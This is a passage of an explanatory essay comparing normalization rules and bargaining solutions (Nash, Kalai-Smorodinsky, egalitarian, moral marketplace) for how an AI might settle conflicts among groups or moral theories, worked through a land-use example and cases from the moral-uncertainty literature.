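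The second definition adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that a vote changes the result when nothing is known about the other votes. If a theory is given a tiny bit more credence, and nothing is known about how the rest is divided, the chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the difference between the theory's scores for them. The benefit of the reversal, as measured by the theory, is that same difference. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging squared differences over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance of the theory's scores. The proof assumes, among other things, that every option is equally likely beforehand to rank first.

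Both arguments support equalising variance, but they depend on choices that someone could reasonably make differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line distance in the first argument isn't obviously the right one. Adding up the absolute differences instead leads to equalising the average distance from the median score, and counting only the largest difference leads to equalising the range. In the second argument, counting the chance of changing a decision but not the benefit leads to equalising the average difference between pairs of options. They favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support, and because they find the assumptions that lead to it more natural.

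The land example shows how much the result depends on those assumptions. With only three options, the average distance of a party's utilities from their median and the average difference between pairs of them are both fixed multiples of their range. Scaling by either measure therefore leads to keeping the land wild, while scaling to equal variance leads to dense building. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by another participant in this research, is less confident than the article and describes the search for a principled method as having failed "in a certain sense".

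Each of these rules at least limits fanaticism when applied to the options at hand. The earlier newcomer, with 0.1% of the weight, added 20 points to Sparse in the raw sum but adds only 0.1 points under equal range.

### Counting the same option twice

Variance depends on how many options there are of each kind. Suppose a planner splits dense settlement into two options, one with the main road on the left and one with it on the right, and nobody cares which is built. The list now has four options, two of them identical in value. With the standard deviations recalculated, Wild scores about 1.07 and each version of Dense about 1.02. Equal variance now favors keeping the land wild, because dense settlement is listed twice.

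MacAskill and colleagues reply that a proper definition of variance must include a *measure*, which assigns each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. If Wild, Sparse and Dense each have size one third, the two versions of Dense get a sixth each, so the duplicate doesn't change the variance. Using a measure also lets the rule handle many theories that have no best or worst option, and so no range.

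But somebody must still choose the sizes. There are many ways to build a town, so dense settlement could reasonably count as half of the possibilities, with wild land and sparse settlement as a quarter each. Those sizes give the same result as listing Dense twice, so the AI keeps the land wild.

### An option that nobody should choose

Now suppose someone adds a fourth use of the land, a waste dump, that scores −100 for A and 0 for B and C. Wild is better for A and no worse for the others, so there is no reason to choose the dump. Adding it still doubles A's range from 100 to 200. On a scale from 0 to 100, A's scores become 100 for Wild, 55 for Sparse, 50 for Dense and 0 for the dump.

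| Equal range | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the dump | 45 | 31.5 | 44 | n/a |
| With the dump | 45 | 51.75 | 66.5 | 0 |

Dense settlement now wins easily, and Wild comes third. In effect, A's share of the weight has fallen from 45% to 29%, because A now has a terrible option to compare the others with. The dump needn't be nearly so bad for Dense to win, since a score of −3 from A would be enough. Equal variance already favoured Dense, and the dump widens its lead.

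Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar case. Abdullah awards a philanthropic grant and has received four proposals. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do.

| Proposal | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
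| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are clearly not a serious contender, and proposing them surely shouldn't change Abdullah's choice among the other three options. But if his credence is evenly split, both equal range and equal variance select the disease programme without the rat proposal and the cash transfers with it. The proposal widens the spread of utilities on the theory on which animals count, so when that theory is rescaled, its preference for the disease programme over cash shrinks to almost nothing.

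Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring each theory's spread only over the Pareto efficient options. The rat experiments and the waste dump then have no effect. Without the dump, equal range again favors keeping the land wild, and equal variance still favors building densely, though by its original narrow margin.

This is an improvement, but an option can be nearly as pointless as the dump and still be Pareto efficient. Suppose the fourth use is a town so crowded that A scores it at −100, while B scores it at 100 and C at 46. C slightly prefers it to ordinary dense settlement, so it stays in the calculation. A's range doubles again, and equal range still selects Dense by the same margin as before. Excluding dominated options therefore doesn't stop a party from profiting by adding alternatives that its opponents hate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes a more general limit: unless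 one party dictates the result, no normalization that yields Pareto efficient outcomes is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Under equal range, for example, C can lie by reporting 51 for Dense instead of 45, which raises the total for Dense to 45.2 and gets C its second choice instead of its last.

### Narrow and broad normalization

Every calculation so far has been *narrow*, measuring each party's spread over the options at hand. *Broad* normalization measures that spread over all the options the AI might ever face, weighted by how likely each is to come up, and keeps the units fixed across decisions. Suppose group B's scores for everything the AI might decide range twice as widely as its scores for this land, while A's and C's don't. Under broad equal range, the total for Dense would drop to 26.5 and the AI would keep the land wild. B would have less influence over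 this decision and more over the ones it cares about most.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version largely because a narrow rule has to treat the stakes of a choice as equal for every theory. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. They also prove that every narrow statistical rule can lead to cycles. When there are only two options, such a rule depends only on which one each theory prefers, so it reduces to a vote weighted by credence. Suppose a theory with 40% credence ranks three options z, y, x from best to worst, a second with 30% ranks them x, z, y, and a third with 30% ranks them y, x, z. The rule then chooses y over x (with 70% of the credence), z over y (70%), and x over z (60%).

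The land example produces no cycle, but its result is almost as odd. When only two options are available, narrow normalization selects Sparse over Wild by 55% to 45% and over Dense by 65% to 35%. When all three are available, Sparse comes last under every rule in the first table. Whoever decides which options the AI considers can therefore influence the result considerably.

Broad normalization avoids this, but it is very hard to use. The AI would have to know where each party places the three uses of the land among everything the AI could conceivably do, and how likely each decision was to arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the probabilities that the decision-maker had before learning anything, so that the scales don't shift as evidence comes in. When the parties are people, their probabilities differ, and somebody must choose one set for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues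 reply that adding up people's utilities already requires a single set of probabilities. They also accept that the broad rule may be impractical, since they mean it as an account of which choice is correct, not as a method for making it.

In their book, published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively take the other side, although MacAskill and Ord worked on both. They think a decision-maker can at least roughly apply a narrow rule. They also argue that if two theories really can't be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so a narrow rule doesn't misrepresent anything. They doubt that cycles would let others exploit the decision-maker, and they dismiss strategic voting because theories can't misreport their rankings.

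That last point doesn't hold for an AI that serves people, because group C can misreport its scores and group B can propose a waste dump. This makes the case much stronger for fixing the scales before anyone knows what the options will be, even if the scales are only a crude estimate of what a broad rule would require.

### Do real comparisons settle the scale?

People compare the strength of one another's preferences all the time, and few would doubt that a man losing his home has more at stake than a neighbour losing part of a view. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, treats such comparisons as possible, though it can be hard to know the right answer. MacAskill and colleagues argue that some comparisons between moral views are real too. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks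 it is outrageous.

If such comparisons exist, they show that the statistical rules can be wrong. For example, one utilitarian theory might count only humans, while another also counts animals but agrees with the first about humans. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the first and raises it to 500 on the second. Equal range shrinks the second theory's scale to a fifth, so the same 100 humans are worth 100 on the first theory and 20 on the second. No rule based only on the pattern of the scores can account for the theories' agreement about humans. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues reject statistical scales as accounts of how theories really compare, and recommend equal variance only where no comparison exists.

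Real comparisons would make the choice of scale less arbitrary, but how much they help depends on how precise they are. Dense beats Wild if B's unit is about 3% larger relative to the others than the table implies, so the AI would need to know its relative size that precisely to choose between them. Nobody can compare the intensity of large groups' preferences that accurately. But Sparse settlement wins if C's unit is a little more than twice as large as the table implies, and rough evidence could show that. If C's members needed the land to live on while A and B mainly cared about how it looked, it would be perverse to insist on equal ranges because the true ratio was uncertain.

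A designer could accept that some people have more at stake and still limit their influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the *utility monster*, a person whose preferences are so strong that she would control almost every decision if each unit of utility counted equally. They note that some people would scale her down for fairness. The same reasoning would scale down C when its members need somewhere to live. Equal variance treats both cases the same way, so a designer who wants to limit the utility monster but not people who need housing has to specify which strong preferences deserve their full weight.

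## How do bargaining solutions resolve a conflict?

The best-known bargaining solution requires a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and measures each party's gains from that point. It never compares one party's units with another's, so it needs no common scale.

A *bargaining problem* consists of a disagreement point and a set of available outcomes, each described by the utilities it gives the parties. A *solution* is a rule that picks one outcome for every problem. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set up the theory for two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences.

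In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap possessions but have no money. Under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own utility scale. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher product.

The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximized the sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill. Compared with Nash's solution, that would raise Bill's gain by a sixth, from 12 to 14, and lower Jack's by a fifth, from 5 to 4, so the product of their gains would fall from 60 to 56. Nash's solution depends on these proportional changes, which would be the same if all of Jack's utilities were ten times as large.

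### Nash's axioms and formula

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four axioms behind the solution:

- *Pareto efficiency*: the rule never passes up a Pareto improvement.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they end up with equal utilities.
- *Scale invariance*: rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
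- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an outcome that the rule did not select doesn't change the selection. (Arrow's condition of the same name, in voting theory, is a different one.)

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than at the disagreement point, it picks the one that maximises (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the outcome and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

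Nash's proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1) and the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). No available outcome can then have utilities adding up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such an outcome, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). Removing the outcomes that aren't available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the fourth axiom it is still the solution.

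The proof assumes that lotteries are available. Nash acknowledged this and noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

When the parties have unequal weights, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard extension that raises each gain to the power of the party's weight:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

Replacing a party's utility u with ku + c doesn't change the result. Subtracting the disagreement utility cancels c, and k multiplies every option's product by the same factor, k^w. In the land example, stretching C's scores to run from 0 to 112 switched the weighted sum's choice from Wild to Dense. Here the same stretch multiplies every product by about 1.02, so the choice stays the same. Splitting a party into two identical parties that share its weight doesn't change the result either.

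A drawback of scale invariance is that the formula would select the same outcome whether group C's members needed the land to live on or wanted it for weekend cottages, provided that their preferences among the lotteries were the same.

### The land, with and without lotteries

Suppose the disagreement point gives every group its worst outcome, a score of 0. No use of the land would give all three groups their worst outcome at once, but a disagreement point doesn't have to be an available option. The choice of disagreement point matters a great deal and needs a separate argument.

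If the AI must pick one of the three uses outright, keeping the land wild gives B and C no gain and dense settlement gives A no gain, so both options have a product of zero. Sparse settlement has a product of 10^0.45 × 20^0.35 × 100^0.20, or about 20.2, so the AI chooses it.

The weights have no effect on this result. Sparse would also win if A had 98% of the weight and the others had 1% each, because with this disagreement point every group can veto the use it likes least. A new party with 0.1% of the weight would have the same veto.

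Allowing lotteries removes the veto. A coin toss between Wild and Dense is worth 50 to both A and B and 22.5 to C, so its product is about 42.6, more than twice that of Sparse.

The best lottery is easy to find because, for every lottery over the three uses, 26 times A's expected score, plus 17 times B's, plus 20 times C's, comes to 2,600. When a total of this kind is fixed, the weighted product is largest if each party's term makes up a share of the total equal to its weight:

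- A's term is 45% of 2,600, or 1,170, so A's expected score is 1,170 ÷ 26 = 45.
- B's term is 35%, or 910, so B's expected score is 910 ÷ 17, or about 53.5.
- C's term is 20%, or 520, so C's expected score is 520 ÷ 20 = 26.

Let p, q and r be the probabilities of Wild, Sparse and Dense. The table of scores gives three equations: 100p + 10q = 45 for A, 20q + 100r = 53.5 for B, and 100q + 45r = 26 for C. The solution is 44.8% for Wild, 2.1% for Sparse and 53.1% for Dense.

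Sparse was certain to be chosen the first time only because it was the one use that left nobody at zero. A lottery can now also leave everyone above zero, and it gives A and B far more than the 10 and 20 they get from Sparse, so the chance of Sparse falls to 2.1%. C gets almost 24 of its 26 points from the chance of Dense, so a very small chance of Sparse is enough to supply the rest. Dense is more likely than Wild, although A has more weight than B, because C likes Dense.

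The probabilities change gradually with the weights. Moving one percentage point of weight from A to B switched the weighted sum's choice from Wild to Dense, but here it only raises the chance of Dense from 53.1% to 54.8%. Very large scores also have much less effect. The newcomer with 0.1% of the weight decided the weighted sum's choice by giving Sparse a score of 20,000. Under Nash's formula with lotteries, that score only raises the chance of Sparse to about 3.8%, and a score of 20 million would have no further effect.

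However, the compromise exists only before the draw. Once the AI has drawn Wild, B and C have their worst outcome. Applying the formula again to the same three uses would lead to another draw, so the AI has to commit to the first result. The axioms don't cover whether B and C would find much consolation in the draw's fairness.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an old objection that if the most a party could hope for changes, its aspirations may change too, and so may a reasonable bargain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing this axiom with *monotonicity* also leads to a unique solution for two parties. Suppose new options increase the most that one party can get for any given level of the other's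 utility, while the other's best possible result stays the same. Monotonicity requires that the first party not end up worse off.

Nash's solution can leave someone worse off even when the options available to them improve. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weight, and each has a favourite option that gives them 100 and the other nothing. A compromise gives them 70 each. Nash's solution is the compromise, because it has the highest product of their two scores, 4,900. If a new option gives Ann 100 and Ben 60, its product is 6,000, so it becomes Nash's solution. Ben drops from 70 to 60, even though adding the option could only raise the most he could get for any given result for Ann.

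The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ann and Ben get 70 each before the new option appears and about 71.4 each afterwards, from a lottery between the new option and Ben's favourite. Ben therefore has no reason to hide or block the new option, which seems an advantage when the parties help to find the options. A defender of the Nash solution could reply that, under Nash, the new option raises Ann's gain by 43% and lowers Ben's by only 14%.

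For the land, with equal weights and 0 as everyone's fallback, each group's largest possible gain is 100, so the solution gives all three the same expected score. The multipliers 26, 17 and 20 add up to 63, so that score is 2,600 ÷ 63, or about 41.3. The lottery that produces it has a 38.8% chance of Wild, 36.3% of Dense and 24.9% of Sparse.

The *egalitarian* solution, one of a kind of rule Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, equalises the gains themselves, not the fractions. It satisfies both monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives but gives up scale invariance, so it again needs a common scale. Here it selects the same lottery as Kalai-Smorodinsky because every group's scores run from 0 to 100. If C's scores ran from 0 to 200, the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery would stay the same, but the chance of Sparse in the egalitarian lottery would fall from 24.9% to 2.7%. A larger scale hurts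 a party here because the party reaches any given number of points sooner, whereas in a weighted sum it helps. C would therefore have a reason to understate its stakes.

Without lotteries, both rules would select Sparse, since Wild and Dense each leave somebody with nothing. With lotteries, the weights affect the outcome as much as the choice of rule does. One natural way to add weights to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to make the fraction of its maximum possible gain that each party receives proportional to its weight.

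| Rule | Wild | Sparse | Dense | Expected scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, weighted | 44.8% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 45.0, 53.5, 26.0 |
| Nash, equal weights | 31.1% | 22.4% | 46.5% | 33.3, 51.0, 43.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, weighted | 53.5% | 5.6% | 40.9% | 54.0, 42.0, 24.0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal weights | 38.8% | 24.9% | 36.3% | 41.3, 41.3, 41.3 |

Dense is the most likely use under Nash's formula, and Wild is the most likely under Kalai-Smorodinsky, whichever weights the designer uses. Nash's formula gives B more because B's gains take less away from the other groups. Each point of B's score is multiplied by 17, and each point of A's by 26. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fixes the ratio between the groups' gains in advance, so B doesn't benefit from taking less away from the others.

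With three or more parties, giving each an equal fraction of its maximum gain can also be wasteful. Suppose two parties want opposite outcomes, each worth 100 to the party that wants it and nothing to the other, while a third party gets 100 from either. A coin toss gives them 50, 50 and 100 on average. Equalising the fractions would cut the third party's gain to 50 without benefiting anyone. The usual fix is to let the third party keep the full 100.

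### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's weighted formula to moral theories, using a person's credences as the weights. Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Anyone using the formula has to stipulate that outcome, which is called the disagreement point.

Suppose there are only two options, two theories disagree about which is better, and each theory's fallback is its worse option. If the person picks the first theory's favourite with probability x and has credence w in that theory, the product is proportional to x^w × (1 − x)^(1 − w), which is largest when x = w. The result is a *random dictator*, a lottery in which each party's favourite option has a probability equal to that party's weight.

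Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. A weighted sum would probably favor refraining. Under Nash's formula, she should eat meat with a probability of 90%. With only two options, the formula doesn't account for the choice being trivial according to one theory and grave according to the other.

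Many people would find such a lottery hard to accept in a matter of life and death. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone who could push George in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and who has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing him. On one version of their bargaining theory, she should push him with a probability of 10%. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to perform whichever action the bargain makes most likely, so she would not push George. That works well enough in this case, but if the AI treated the weighted Nash lottery for the land this way, it would build densely for certain, and A would lose the 45 points that the bargain was supposed to secure for it.

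A third option allows real compromise. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, one option gives two theories utilities of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives them 0.7 each. With a fallback of 0 for both, Nash's formula selects the compromise when credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

A weighted sum on the same scale also selects the compromise over exactly that range, so the example doesn't by itself favour bargaining. The two rules give different results outside the range. At 80% credence in the first theory, the weighted sum selects that theory's favourite option. Nash's formula leaves the second theory some influence by selecting a lottery with a one-third chance of the first theory's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise, which gives the theories expected utilities of 0.8 and about 0.47.

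The formula fails if one theory is indifferent between all the options, including the fallback. That theory's gain is then always zero, which makes every product zero. Greaves calls this a bad result. A designer could leave out any theory with no stake in the decision, but that exclusion doesn't follow from the formula.

### Deciding separately or together

Nash's formula can give different answers depending on which decisions it is applied to together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell shows the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

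| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

The money matters more on the utilitarian theory, and the killing matters more on common-sense morality. If Jenny makes the two choices separately, each has only two options and the theories disagree about both, so under Nash's formula she tosses a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. She has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories.

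If she makes the choices together, with a fallback of −10 for each theory, the formula selects letting two die and funding work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Each theory's preferred option is rejected on the question to which that theory gives less weight. Deciding separately therefore misses a large Pareto improvement.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem, because nobody can make all the decisions of a lifetime at once and they see no principled way to divide those decisions into smaller groups. A weighted sum avoids the problem as long as the moral questions are separate and the scales stay fixed. Rescaling the theories for each choice would bring the problem back, because with equal credences and equal ranges, each of Jenny's choices would be a tie.

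Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural way to draw the line, which is to count as a person's options the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together. But no human can settle on a complete plan for the rest of her life.

This is a reasonable answer for Jenny. It is less satisfactory for an AI, because what the system should do with a piece of land would then depend on how far ahead it could plan. Two systems serving the same people, with the same information and weights, could reach different decisions because one could consider a thousand tracts together and the other only ten. The system that considered more tracts would find more trades that benefited everyone, so it is probably sensible to bundle as many decisions as is practical, though a designer would still have to decide how many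 that is.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Maximising Nash's weighted product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm rises more slowly as a gain gets larger, so the formula favours options that spread expected gains evenly over the theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as aversion to moral risk.

In one illustration, a person has equal credence in two theories, and two states of the world are equally likely. Option a gives the theories utilities of 2 and 1 in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. Option b gives them 2 and 1 in both states. If the theories share a scale, both options have a credence-weighted sum of 1.5. With a fallback of zero, the credence-weighted Nash product is higher for a (1.5) than for b (about 1.41), because a has the same expected utility on each theory.

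The formula applies that kind of caution, which may look attractive, only to differences between theories. A gamble with an even chance of triumph or disaster under every theory counts as no riskier than an option that is reliably mediocre under every theory, if their expected utilities are the same.

James can divide his charitable budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare, and is unsure which does more good per dollar because he is unsure how much animal suffering counts. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's utility rises linearly with spending on its favoured cause, maximising a weighted sum of these utilities puts the whole budget into one cause unless the two tie. Nash's formula, with each theory's worst outcome as its fallback, splits the budget in proportion to his credence in each theory.

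Nash's formula, though, gives the same value to splitting a budget between causes as to tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. They conclude that either the utilities aren't linear in money, perhaps because extra money does less and less good, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause. In her slides, Greaves adds that people feel the same pull towards hedging when they are unsure about facts, where Nash's formula doesn't recommend it.

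Kaczmarek and colleagues take the wish to split donations more seriously. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way, and their approach gives each moral theory control of a proportional share of the resources. But their intuition favours dividing money and offers little support for drawing lots. The same distinction applies to the land. If each group's score depended only on the proportion of the land in each use, the AI could zone 44.8% as wild, 53.1% as dense and 2.1% as sparse, and every group would have the same expected score as under the lottery. Zoning looks much better than a single draw because no group ends up with nothing, but Nash's formula can't explain that preference, since the expected scores are the same.

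The formula also ranks some lotteries above every option in them, which violates the independence premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to a weighted sum of utilities must give up part of expected utility theory. Anyone who shares Diamond's view that a coin toss can be the fairer choice will see it as an advantage.

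In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked Nash bargaining below a weighted sum that equalises the spread of each theory's scores. Their reasons were that bargaining's results depend on how decisions are bundled and that it is risk-averse in an unappealing way. They thought the best argument for the opposite ranking was that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they leave open which approach is better. This more cautious verdict seems right, since the weighted sum also has difficulty with bundling whenever the scales are reset for each decision.

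## How much depends on what happens without agreement?

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is at least partly a matter of fact. A union that rejects a pay offer may go on strike, and both sides can estimate what they would lose. When an AI works out a bargain on its parties' behalf, there are no talks to break down, so there is no such outcome to estimate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that, for moral theories, the task is simply to select a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. The disagreement point normally helps to explain why a bargain is reasonable, but here the designer has to decide which bargains are reasonable before choosing it.

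### Fallbacks for the land

The table applies Nash's weighted formula to the three-group example, with lotteries allowed and weights of 45%, 35% and 20%. Only the fallback changes from row to row.

| Fallback | Its value to A, B and C | Wild | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst outcome | 0, 0, 0 | 44.8% | 2.1% | 53.1% |
| A derelict building site | 30, 0, 0 | 61.4% | 1.5% | 37.2% |
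| Random dictator | 47, 39, 35.75 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| The land stays wild | 100, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Group B builds on it anyway | 0, 100, 45 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The derelict site is an invented fallback that A would like a little and the others not at all. If A's score is multiplied by 26, B's by 17 and C's by 20, the results always add up to 2,600. A's fallback score of 30 accounts for 780 of that total, and the formula divides the remaining 1,820 in proportion to the weights. This raises A's expected score from 45 to 61.5. With a fallback of zero, A would need 61.5% of the weight to do as well.

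If the fallback is the random dictator, each group's favourite use is chosen with probability equal to the group's weight, and bargaining leads to that same lottery. Every lottery over the three uses is Pareto efficient, so no group can do better than this one without another group doing worse. The same is true of the last two rows. For this land, any fallback that is itself an available decision will also be the final decision.

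Using each group's worst outcome as its fallback makes the result depend on which options are on the list, even though the method treats everyone alike and requires no forecast. If someone adds the waste dump that A scores at −100 and the others at 0, A's fallback drops to −100. The chance of Wild then falls from 44.8% to zero, and the formula selects Dense with a probability of about 98%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst outcome only among Pareto efficient options. As with normalization, that excludes the dump but not the overcrowded town, so group B could still gain by proposing the town.

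As fallbacks, keeping the present state of the world and having the AI do nothing can lead to opposite results. If the fallback is the present state, the land stays wild, even if group A has only 1% of the weight. If the AI does nothing and group B has the money and machines to build, the land becomes a town. The weights have no effect in either case.

Forecasting what people would do without the AI also favors the strong. Suppose A and B would fight over the land with equal chances of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of its value to everyone. The fallback is then worth 40 to A, 40 to B and 18 to C, and the chance of Sparse drops to 0.4%, because C takes no part in the fight. The practical argument for such a fallback is that powerful groups may refuse any arrangement that gives them less than they could take by force. That may be a reason to expect such a bargain, but it doesn't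 make the bargain fair.

The random dictator at least uses the weights, and it guarantees each party some chance of its favourite option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the definition doesn't specify which option a party would pick if it had two equally good favourites, and the other parties may care a great deal about that choice.

### Giving each party its own share

People who fail to make a deal in a market keep what they own. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this as the fallback in what they call *moral marketplace theory*. The decision-maker divides her resources among imaginary representatives of the moral theories, in proportion to her credence in each theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they make a contract only if it benefits both sides.

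In one case, Jane is giving away her fortune. She finds two theories plausible: one recommends funding deworming pills for distant children, and the other recommends funding local soup kitchens. The theories' representatives have nothing to offer each other, so Jane splits the money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

In another case, the representatives would waste the money if they didn't make a deal. Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues score the result as follows:

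- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

The fallback of spending half on fertility and half on contraception scores 0 on both theories. The product of the two theories' gains over that fallback is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money buys bed nets. That option scores 3 on both theories.

This version uses Nash's original, unweighted formula, so Jane's credences affect the result only through the fallback. If she had 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the fallback would be worth 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. About 88% of the money would then go to bed nets and 12% to fertility treatment.

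The proposal also addresses a problem Nash's formula has when one theory is indifferent between the options. George can spend his savings on a car or on saving a child's life. Utilitarianism requires him to save the child, while common-sense morality permits either. The common-sense representative has nothing to gain from any deal, so Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may spend the common-sense share of his savings either way, but must spend the utilitarian share on the child. The more plausible he finds utilitarianism, the more morality requires him to spend on the child.

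When resources can't be divided, the representatives enter a lottery instead, and each one's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in that theory. This is the random dictator again, but the representatives can often agree on an option they both prefer to the lottery. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all of one group and none of the other, or leave both shafts alone, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is evenly divided between a theory that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin between the two full rescues has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving the shafts alone is worth 18 and 9 (the paper's table has 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice), so both representatives would agree to do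 that.

If the land could be zoned, the groups would take their own shares of the tract, leaving 45% wild, building densely on 35% and settling 20% sparsely. But if roads and noise from B's town spoiled A's forest, the groups would have losses to bargain over.

This is probably the most natural fallback for someone dividing her own budget, because the money is clearly hers. An AI that serves a whole population has no such starting point, and equal shares would produce very different bargains from shares based on existing property. In real markets, the law also forbids owners from using their property to injure people, so a designer would have to decide whether the imaginary owners face similar limits.

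### Threats

Once the fallback affects the result, parties have a reason to change it. Suppose the fallback is the derelict site, worth 30 to A, and group B can commit to ruining the site if there is no agreement. The fallback is then worth 0 to A. B's expected score rises from 37.5 to 53.5 and A's falls from 61.5 to 45, although B would gain nothing from the ruined site.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations like this by having each party first commit to what it will do if the talks fail. These commitments together determine the disagreement point, so a party may threaten an action that would hurt itself if that action would hurt the other party enough. Ordinary bargainers have some reason for restraint because they may have to carry out their threats, but that reason disappears in a simulated negotiation that always ends in agreement.

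Some other solutions reward threats just as directly. One is the *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive), which applies when the parties can transfer utility to one another, as they can with money. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the CoCo value determines bargaining strength by splitting the players into two coalitions, each of which tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the other coalition counts as much as helping one's own.

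For example, two people can share 100 if they cooperate and get nothing otherwise. One of them can also burn down the other's barn, in which case he would lose 20 and the owner would lose 60. That would leave him 40 ahead of the owner, and the CoCo value adds half of this difference to his half of the 100. He gets 70 and the owner gets 30. Without the option of arson, each would get 50.

An alternative from the same forum discussion, called the *ROSE value*, is meant to remove this advantage. Its central result is that giving each player a button that destroys some of the other's utility doesn't change the payoffs, however powerful the buttons are. The proposal still has difficulty with conditional threats, and a later attempt to fix this had the same weakness.

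A rule that ignores threats must also distinguish them from ordinary refusals to trade. One objector described a baker, Bob, who has baked bread and can give it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away doesn't benefit him, so the rule treats this as a threat and has Alice pay one cent, which is too little for any baker to make a living. A sensible reply is that Bob should negotiate before he bakes, when refusing would save him flour and work. The rule would then give different results for the same loaf depending on when the bargaining starts, just as Nash's formula can depend on which decisions it covers.

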